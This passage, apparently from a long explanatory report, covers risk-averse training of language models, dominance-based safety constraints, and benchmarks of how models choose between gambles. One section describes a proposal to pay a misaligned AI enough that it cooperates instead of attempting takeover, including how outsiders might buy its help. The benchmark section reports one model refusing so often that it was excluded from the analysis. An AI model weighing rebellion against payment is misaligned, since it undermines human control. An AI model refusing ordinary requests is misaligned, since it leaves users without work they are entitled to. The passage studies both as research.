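| VaR | None | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% | Lower |

For comparison, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses and 55% of the starting model's were safe. So most of the improvement comes from having a cost constraint at all. The paper says that RAD models are consistently safer than both baselines, but the uniform and VaR versions score lower than Safe RLHF on this measure.

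The first three rows come closest to testing the order as a setting. The share of safe responses rises from 92% to 94% to 96%, and the margin of wins over losses on HarmBench rises from −1.8 to 5.3 to 9.7 points. Both trends are in the direction expected from raising the order. But with three runs per version and a spread of 5 points for the uniform version, the difference in safe responses could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench result for the power weights is more reliable, since its win and loss rates vary by only 2 to 3 points across seeds.

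Even that advantage depends on which model the power version is compared with. Against the starting model, it won 71.0% of HarmBench comparisons and lost 14.1%, a margin of 56.9 points. Against the same model, Safe RLHF won 68.1% and lost 11.5%, which is nearly the same margin, at 56.6 points.

Helpfulness doesn't follow the order either. The order-3 (linear) weights reduced helpfulness relative to Safe RLHF, but the order-4 (power) weights did not. If λ simply controlled caution, the order-4 weights should have reduced helpfulness at least as much as the order-3 weights.

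The CVaR version shows a clearer trade-off. Compared with Safe RLHF, it reduced the average cost of the worst tenth of responses by about five times the spread across seeds, but its average cost over all responses was higher. The power version improved on its own weighted measure by about as much as the spread, and the linear version did not improve on its own measure.

RAD and Safe RLHF also use different training algorithms. Safe RLHF trains with a second network that predicts future reward, while RAD uses a simpler method that compares two responses to the same prompt, so some of the difference in their results may come from the algorithm rather than the constraint. Comparing RAD's versions with one another avoids this problem, though a gap of 10 may be harder to reach under some weightings than under others.

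### What the constraint guarantees

RAD's one-sided gap counts decreases in cost but not increases, so a model can satisfy the constraint while getting worse overall. Suppose the starting model's responses all have a cost of 0, and the new model's have a cost of −12 in 90% of cases and 200 in the rest. The unweighted gap is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new model satisfies the constraint, although its average cost has risen from 0 to 9.2.

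Tail weights make this harder but don't always prevent it. With CVaR weights on the worst tenth of responses, the example model fails because the gap there is 0. Power weights with λ = 2 give the lowest-cost 90% of responses a total weight of 0.9³, or 0.729, so the gap is about 8.7 and the model also fails. If the good responses have a cost of −14 instead of −12, the gap under the power weights is about 10.2 and the model passes again.

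Chittepu and colleagues state that the reduction in weighted risk equals the gap in the right direction minus the gap in the wrong direction, which they call the reverse violation. The constraint therefore guarantees a reduction of κ only if reverse violations vanish. Chittepu and colleagues say these typically approach zero as training converges, but they report only the difference between the two gaps. That difference favoured the new model over the starting model under every weighting, so reverse violations did not cancel the gains in this experiment. An upper limit on the reverse violation would close the loophole and make the constraint much closer to a real dominance constraint.

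Even under full dominance, some responses could get worse, because dominance compares the distributions of costs pooled over all prompts, regardless of which prompt produced which cost. A model could become more harmful on medical questions and less harmful on questions about weapons, and still dominate the starting model overall. To rule this out, a developer would have to impose the constraint on each kind of request separately, with fewer samples for each.

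The cost is a learned score, and the difference between two scores reflects how reliably people judge one response more harmful than the other. Under the standard model of such comparisons, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If annotators judge one response worse than a harmless reply 99% of the time, its cost is about 4.6 higher than that reply's. If they judge another response worse 99.9% of the time, the difference is about 6.9. These scores could be the same even if the second harm were a million times greater than the first. A model that respects dominance on this scale produces fewer responses that people recognise as harmful, but the scale doesn't measure the size of a catastrophe. Training on sampled responses also can't penalise a harm that never appears in the samples.

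This is also a reason to be careful about higher orders. First-order dominance depends only on the order of outcomes from better to worse, so it is unchanged by any stretching of the scale that preserves this order. Squared and cubed shortfalls also depend on the distances between outcomes, so a third-order constraint on a learned cost would rely on distances that the cost model was never trained to get right.

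### Training for higher orders

No published work appears to train a language model with a second- or higher-order dominance constraint. The nearest approach is a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as maximising the CVaR of the reward at one chosen fraction instead of the average reward. A second-order constraint would cover every fraction at once.

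Instead of imposing a constraint, a developer can train directly on an order-based score. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for any weighting of ranks, including the expected minimum of k draws. For each sampled response, the method averages the scores of all groups of k responses in the batch that include it, then subtracts the average score of the groups that leave it out. The difference is the credit the response receives in training.

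Suppose a batch has rewards of 0, 4, 6 and 10. The table compares the credits for raising the average with those for raising the expected minimum of two draws, which is the rank score at order 3.

| Reward | Credit when training on the average | Credit when training on the minimum of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.67 | −4.67 |
| 4 | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 2.00 |

Training on the average pushes hardest towards the response with reward 10. At order 3, that response earns no more credit than the one with reward 6, because both have higher rewards than any other response they could be paired with. The strongest push is away from the response with reward 0. Unlike RAD's bonus, these credits also depend on how bad the worst response is. If its reward were −100 instead of 0, its credit would fall to about −105.

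The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average for the chosen k. But in a simple test with a known answer, a larger k made them noisier, so a high order would need larger batches or more training.

The paper's language-model experiments use mathematics problems. They mostly put the weight on the best responses to encourage exploration, which is the opposite of caution. One experiment targets a bad tail instead. Parmas and colleagues penalised length only in the two longest of every four responses, while rewarding correct answers in the top two. Very long responses disappeared, and accuracy stayed close to its level without the penalty. When they penalised length in every response, the model collapsed into short, poor answers. Penalising only the tail can therefore work better than penalising every response, at least when the penalised property is as easy to measure as length.

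RAD and Order-Grad both change how often a model produces bad responses, which is different from giving an agent an attitude to risk. A model trained with λ set to 2 might rarely write anything harmful and still take reckless gambles with a user's money. Neither paper tests its trained models on a choice like the one between the sure 4 and the coin gamble, so neither shows whether a setting used in training carries over to an agent's decisions.

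## Whose risk attitude an AI agent should have

A developer who can make an agent more cautious or bolder still has to decide whose attitude to risk it should have. The user usually bears the consequences, but the developer may be held responsible for them, and some of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the decision.

### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an AI agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good outcomes, and its developer fixes its attitude or allows only a narrow range. Human agents work under similar arrangements. A personal assistant and a client can decide between themselves how the assistant should act, while the American Bar Association sets standards for how lawyers act for their clients.

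The argument for making the agent a proxy is that people differ widely in their attitudes to risk and judge an agent's actions by their own. Even an assistant that knew exactly how much Nate likes each restaurant would book the wrong one for him if it were as cautious as Kate.

A faithful proxy would also have to copy choices that violate expected utility theory. In Maurice Allais's example, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function over money produces both preferences, so the shortfall score can't reproduce them at any order or target. The rank score can reproduce them at every whole-number order from 4 to 17. At order 4, the first gamble scores about $974,000, less than the sure million, while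 the 10% chance of $5 million scores $5,000 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores about $1,300. A proxy for someone with these preferences would need rank weighting and some protection against the losing trades it allows.

Clatterbuck and colleagues first argue for the tool on grounds of responsibility, because an agent with a reckless attitude to risk can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. If the loss falls on someone who never agreed to the risk, the developer has a weak defence in saying that the agent matched its user's attitude. The developer is also better able than any one user to account for the risk that copies of the agent will make the same mistake at once.

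Copying a user's risk attitude is also difficult in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's answers about hypothetical choices don't predict what they actually do. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues tested whether language models could match a described person's risk attitude. The models did reasonably well in simple cases and worse in complex ones.

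### One task under both models

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to launch a new checkout page before a holiday sale. Launching tonight has an even chance of adding $10,000 to profits or adding nothing. Waiting for more tests adds a sure $4,000. In thousands of dollars, the choice is between the coin gamble and a sure 4.

A proxy first has to estimate the owner's order. Under the rank score, the proxy launches if that order is below about 2.32 and waits if it is higher. A tool with its order fixed at 3 scores the launch at only $2,500, so it waits whoever the owner is. Waiting suits a cautious owner but costs a risk-neutral owner $1,000 on average each time.

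Now suppose that launching tonight also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing customers' card details, which would cost the customers $2 million in total. Their expected loss is $2,000, twice what the owner expects to gain by launching instead of waiting. A pure proxy for a bold owner would launch anyway, but the owner's attitude to the shop's profits is no guide to this risk, because the customers bear the loss.

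For this task, it makes sense for the developer and the owner each to set part of the agent's risk attitude. The developer could forbid any launch with more than a tiny chance of exposing customers' data, and leave the trade-off over profits to the owner. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise ask what limits society and developers should place on agents' risk attitudes.

The training method affects who can choose the agent's risk attitude. RAD's adjustable weights are fixed once training ends, so the developer makes the choice. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead trains one model that takes a CVaR level as an input, and tests whether it responds properly to levels not used in training. With such a model, the developer could set the range and the user could pick a level within it.

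### Caution about the agent's own resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, discusses a different attitude, an AI's risk aversion about resources under its own control, such as money and computing power. It proposes that companies train AIs to have this attitude as a failsafe in case an AI ends up with goals that its developers did not intend.

Such an AI might try to escape human control because it has nothing to lose. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money, within limits, on its own goals. But a risk-neutral AI that thought it had a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half of the universe's resources in return.

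A risk-averse AI would settle for far less. Forethought recommends exponential utility, written as

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α is its absolute risk aversion, called z earlier. Forethought's main example sets α at 0.01. Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one brings it unlimited wealth, which has a utility of 1. Suppose also that the AI sees a 50% chance of success, and a 51% chance that humans will honour a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

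0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought rounds the figure up to $394, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year. A larger prize for rebellion does not change the figure, because the utility function is already at its maximum.

Making an AI more risk-averse does not always make it safer. If α were above about 0.07, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394. A much lower α can still work, but it makes the AI's cooperation more expensive. At an α of 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk neutral about gambles of $1,000, and its cooperation costs about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day.

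The rank score is a poor substitute because it has no ceiling. If a successful rebellion is worth W, the promised payment at order n must be at least W × (0.5/0.51)ⁿ⁻¹. At order 3 that is 96% of W. If W is $100 trillion, the order has to reach about 1,330 before $394 is enough. The shortfall score has a ceiling at its target. With a target of $1,000 at order 11, a payment of about $325 is enough, and with a target of $10,000 at order 101, about $386. As the target rises in step with the order, the shortfall formula approaches the exponential one, and so does the required payment.

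An agent with exponential utility also makes the same choices however much it already owns, unlike an agent using the shortfall score. Its trainers can therefore tell whether it chose correctly without knowing what it owns or expects to receive.

### The agent's pay and the user's profit

An agent can be cautious with its own resources without being equally cautious with the user's. But suppose the checkout agent has an α of 0.01, earns $10 for every $1,000 it adds to the shop's profits, and chooses based on those earnings. Waiting then pays it $40, and launching pays it $100 or nothing. It values that gamble at about $38, so it waits, even if the owner would rather launch.

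Forethought proposes changing the agent's pay. Hedge funds already do this with traders, who are cautious about their own wealth, because their bosses want them to be closer to risk neutral about the fund's. If the agent got about $22 for adding $4,000 and about $69 for adding $10,000, it would value the launch at about $29 and would launch. This pay rises faster than the shop's profits, by just enough to cancel the agent's caution. A different pay schedule could make it act like an agent at order 3.

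So a developer would choose two settings. One is α, which governs what the agent would risk for its own gain. The other is the order of stochastic dominance, or whatever rule the developer or user prefers, applied to the results of the task. Both the proxy and the tool model concern the second setting.

### Objections to the proposal

The AI will take the deal only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so the deal fails if the AI is nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed. Forethought accepts this, but hopes that weaker AIs, which would have reason to take the deal, could do much of the work of making later AIs safe.

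A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this removes the chance of "warning shots", because the AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could be paid to give compelling evidence of its misalignment, which would serve as a warning without the damage. A failed takeover would probably be harder to dismiss than a paid confession, but relying on one for a warning means risking a successful takeover.

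Outsiders could also try to buy the AI's help. Forethought replies that a risk-averse AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size, and that developers can build a record of paying. If the AI gives developers a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider a 50% chance of paying, no offer from the outsider, however large, will win its help. But this also makes a trusted outsider dangerous. If the AI gave the outsider a 55% chance of paying, an offer of about $240 would be enough.

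Exponential utility also makes an agent extremely averse to losses. With an α of 0.01, it would give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000. If such an AI cared about human welfare, it might refuse a useful instruction that slightly raised the risk of disaster. Forethought argues that paying the AI reduces the problem, because it could spend the money on making a disaster less severe. If the AI is at least 90% sure it could do this, it will accept instructions that multiply the risk by about 10. To accept one that multiplies a tiny risk by 1,000, it must be 99.9% sure. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

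The most serious doubt is whether training on low stakes would carry over to high stakes. Developers can train an AI on gambles over small sums, but nobody can safely train one on a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then offered it astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran to 39%. These are substantial improvements, but even the best method failed about three times in ten, which is too often for a failsafe. Zhang and colleagues call consistent success an open problem.

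Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the risk attitude as part of a model's character. They trained four open models to behave as if they always had a written description that included "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". When the test questions took unfamiliar forms, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the usual format. On the two Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down the favourable gamble in every test near the point of indifference. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more than before.

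In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to hours of computing time and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weak effect on users' money suits Forethought's plan, which depends on keeping an agent's attitude to risk with its own pay separate from its attitude to risk with a user's money. But even a weak effect might make an agent trained to be careful with its own pay more careful with a user's savings than the user wants. Thornley co-authored both studies, so the proposal still lacks an independent test.

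### How current models choose

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026). They offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent.

In one test the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, the sure amount ran from 5 to 15, and each model saw every choice 50 times. A model that always maximises expected value scores about 9.5 on this scale, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Rewording the question or adding irrelevant details barely moved GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 moved by up to 1.5 tokens, depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than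 the others, but its figures measure spread, so they show the opposite.)

The scores are probably stable because newer models calculate the average and choose accordingly. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that the order and framing of gambles affect conversational models but not models trained to reason, and that training in mathematics is probably a key cause of the difference. If so, a stable score may come from a habit of calculating that a different kind of task would not trigger.

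The stakes still matter. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested the models on gambles that paid half or one and a half times their average, with averages from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far below the average each model's certainty equivalent was and the order at which the rank score would give the same value.

| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million | Matching rank order |
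|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | 2.00 rising to 2.25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | 2.15 rising to 2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | 2.15 rising to 2.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% | 2.32 rising to 2.94 |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of the average | Within 4% of the average | Close to 2 |

No single order describes the four frontier models, because the rank score discounts a gamble by the same percentage at any scale, while the models' discounts change with scale. Exponential utility fits even worse, because with an α that gave a 5% discount at $10, the $10 million gamble would be worth little more than its worst outcome.

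On the token gamble, five of the nine models tested were more cautious when a person would benefit than when they would benefit themselves. Opus 5 scored 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a person, and Kimi K3 scored 9.60 and 7.76. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not distinguish between recipients. None of the nine was strongly risk averse about its own tokens. Forethought wants roughly the reverse, with an AI being cautious about its own resources and having a flexible attitude to risk with the user's.

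Linking the tokens to something of value made most models more cautious. The reward was either money for a person or, for an AI, extra computing power or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount.

Newer models also respond less to the details of a situation. Across 21 situations, the context shifted the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11, GPT-4o in 10 and DeepSeek V3 in 5. It shifted the choices of each of their successors in only one, a choice between investments for a teachers' pension fund. The older models could usually calculate the average too, but they more often chose against it because of the context.

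Anthropic's Opus models are the exception. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. An agent built on Opus 5.5 might not follow any risk setting consistently.

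### Are the attitudes consistent?

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separately measured how dangerous a model thinks a situation is and what it does about it. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone through wind, assessed patients in an emergency department and managed an investment portfolio. The models and people rated the risk from 0 to 100, and Sun and colleagues sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive. Each model completed 100 trials of each task.

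When a model gave similar risk ratings, it usually made the same decision, from 80% of the time for Grok 4 to nearly 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of the models from cautious to aggressive was identical in the medical and investment tasks. The drone task's ranking was much less similar (a rank correlation of 0.33, which could easily be chance), because Grok 4 was the most aggressive model there and the most cautious in the other two. Without Grok 4 all three rankings are identical, but that leaves only five models, and a buyer would need to know if a model's risk attitude changes this much between tasks.

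The models also covered a much narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did. Very cautious and very bold users would therefore not find an existing model that suits them, and would need an adjustable one.

Buyers may not be able to tell the models apart anyway. The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?*, a news article from October 2026, describes further work by the same group. Experts ranked unlabelled records of models' decisions by riskiness, and people often misjudged how much risk a model would take. The group also found that models' risk attitudes differed greatly before and after training on human feedback, so developers are already setting these attitudes, whether or not they mean to.

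### Fitting an order to choices

An order can be fitted to someone's choices only if the numbers in the gambles measure what that person cares about. Someone who simply maximises expected utility, and whose utility is the logarithm of money, would value the gambles in the table at 13% below their average and so would appear to have a rank order of 2.45. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't separate an attitude to risk from the declining value of extra money.

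The autonomy scenario is a more extreme case. Opus 5 could make 14 of every 100 decisions without review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. In one response it chose the 14. If more autonomy is better, that choice implies an order above 5. But the model explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If that explanation is accurate, the choice is almost no evidence of its risk attitude. The study by Sun and colleagues has no common outcome scale, so it can show which of two models takes more risk but not how much expected value either would give up.

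Gambles with equally likely outcomes also can't show which score an agent uses. An agent that values the coin gamble at 4 could be using the rank score at order 2.32, or the shortfall score at order 2.36 with a target of 10. If offered a gain of 1 with a one-in-a-million chance of a loss, an agent using this rank score would accept a possible loss of up to about 756,000, while one using this shortfall score would accept only up to about 60,000. A test meant to predict how an agent treats catastrophes would have to include rare, large losses.

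In a long task, an agent could apply its risk attitude to each step or to the total result. Tests based on single choices can't show which it does, and Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with what they do as agents. A better test would give an agent a long task with a known payoff, let it discover the odds as it worked, and compare its total results with those of a program that followed the chosen dominance order exactly.
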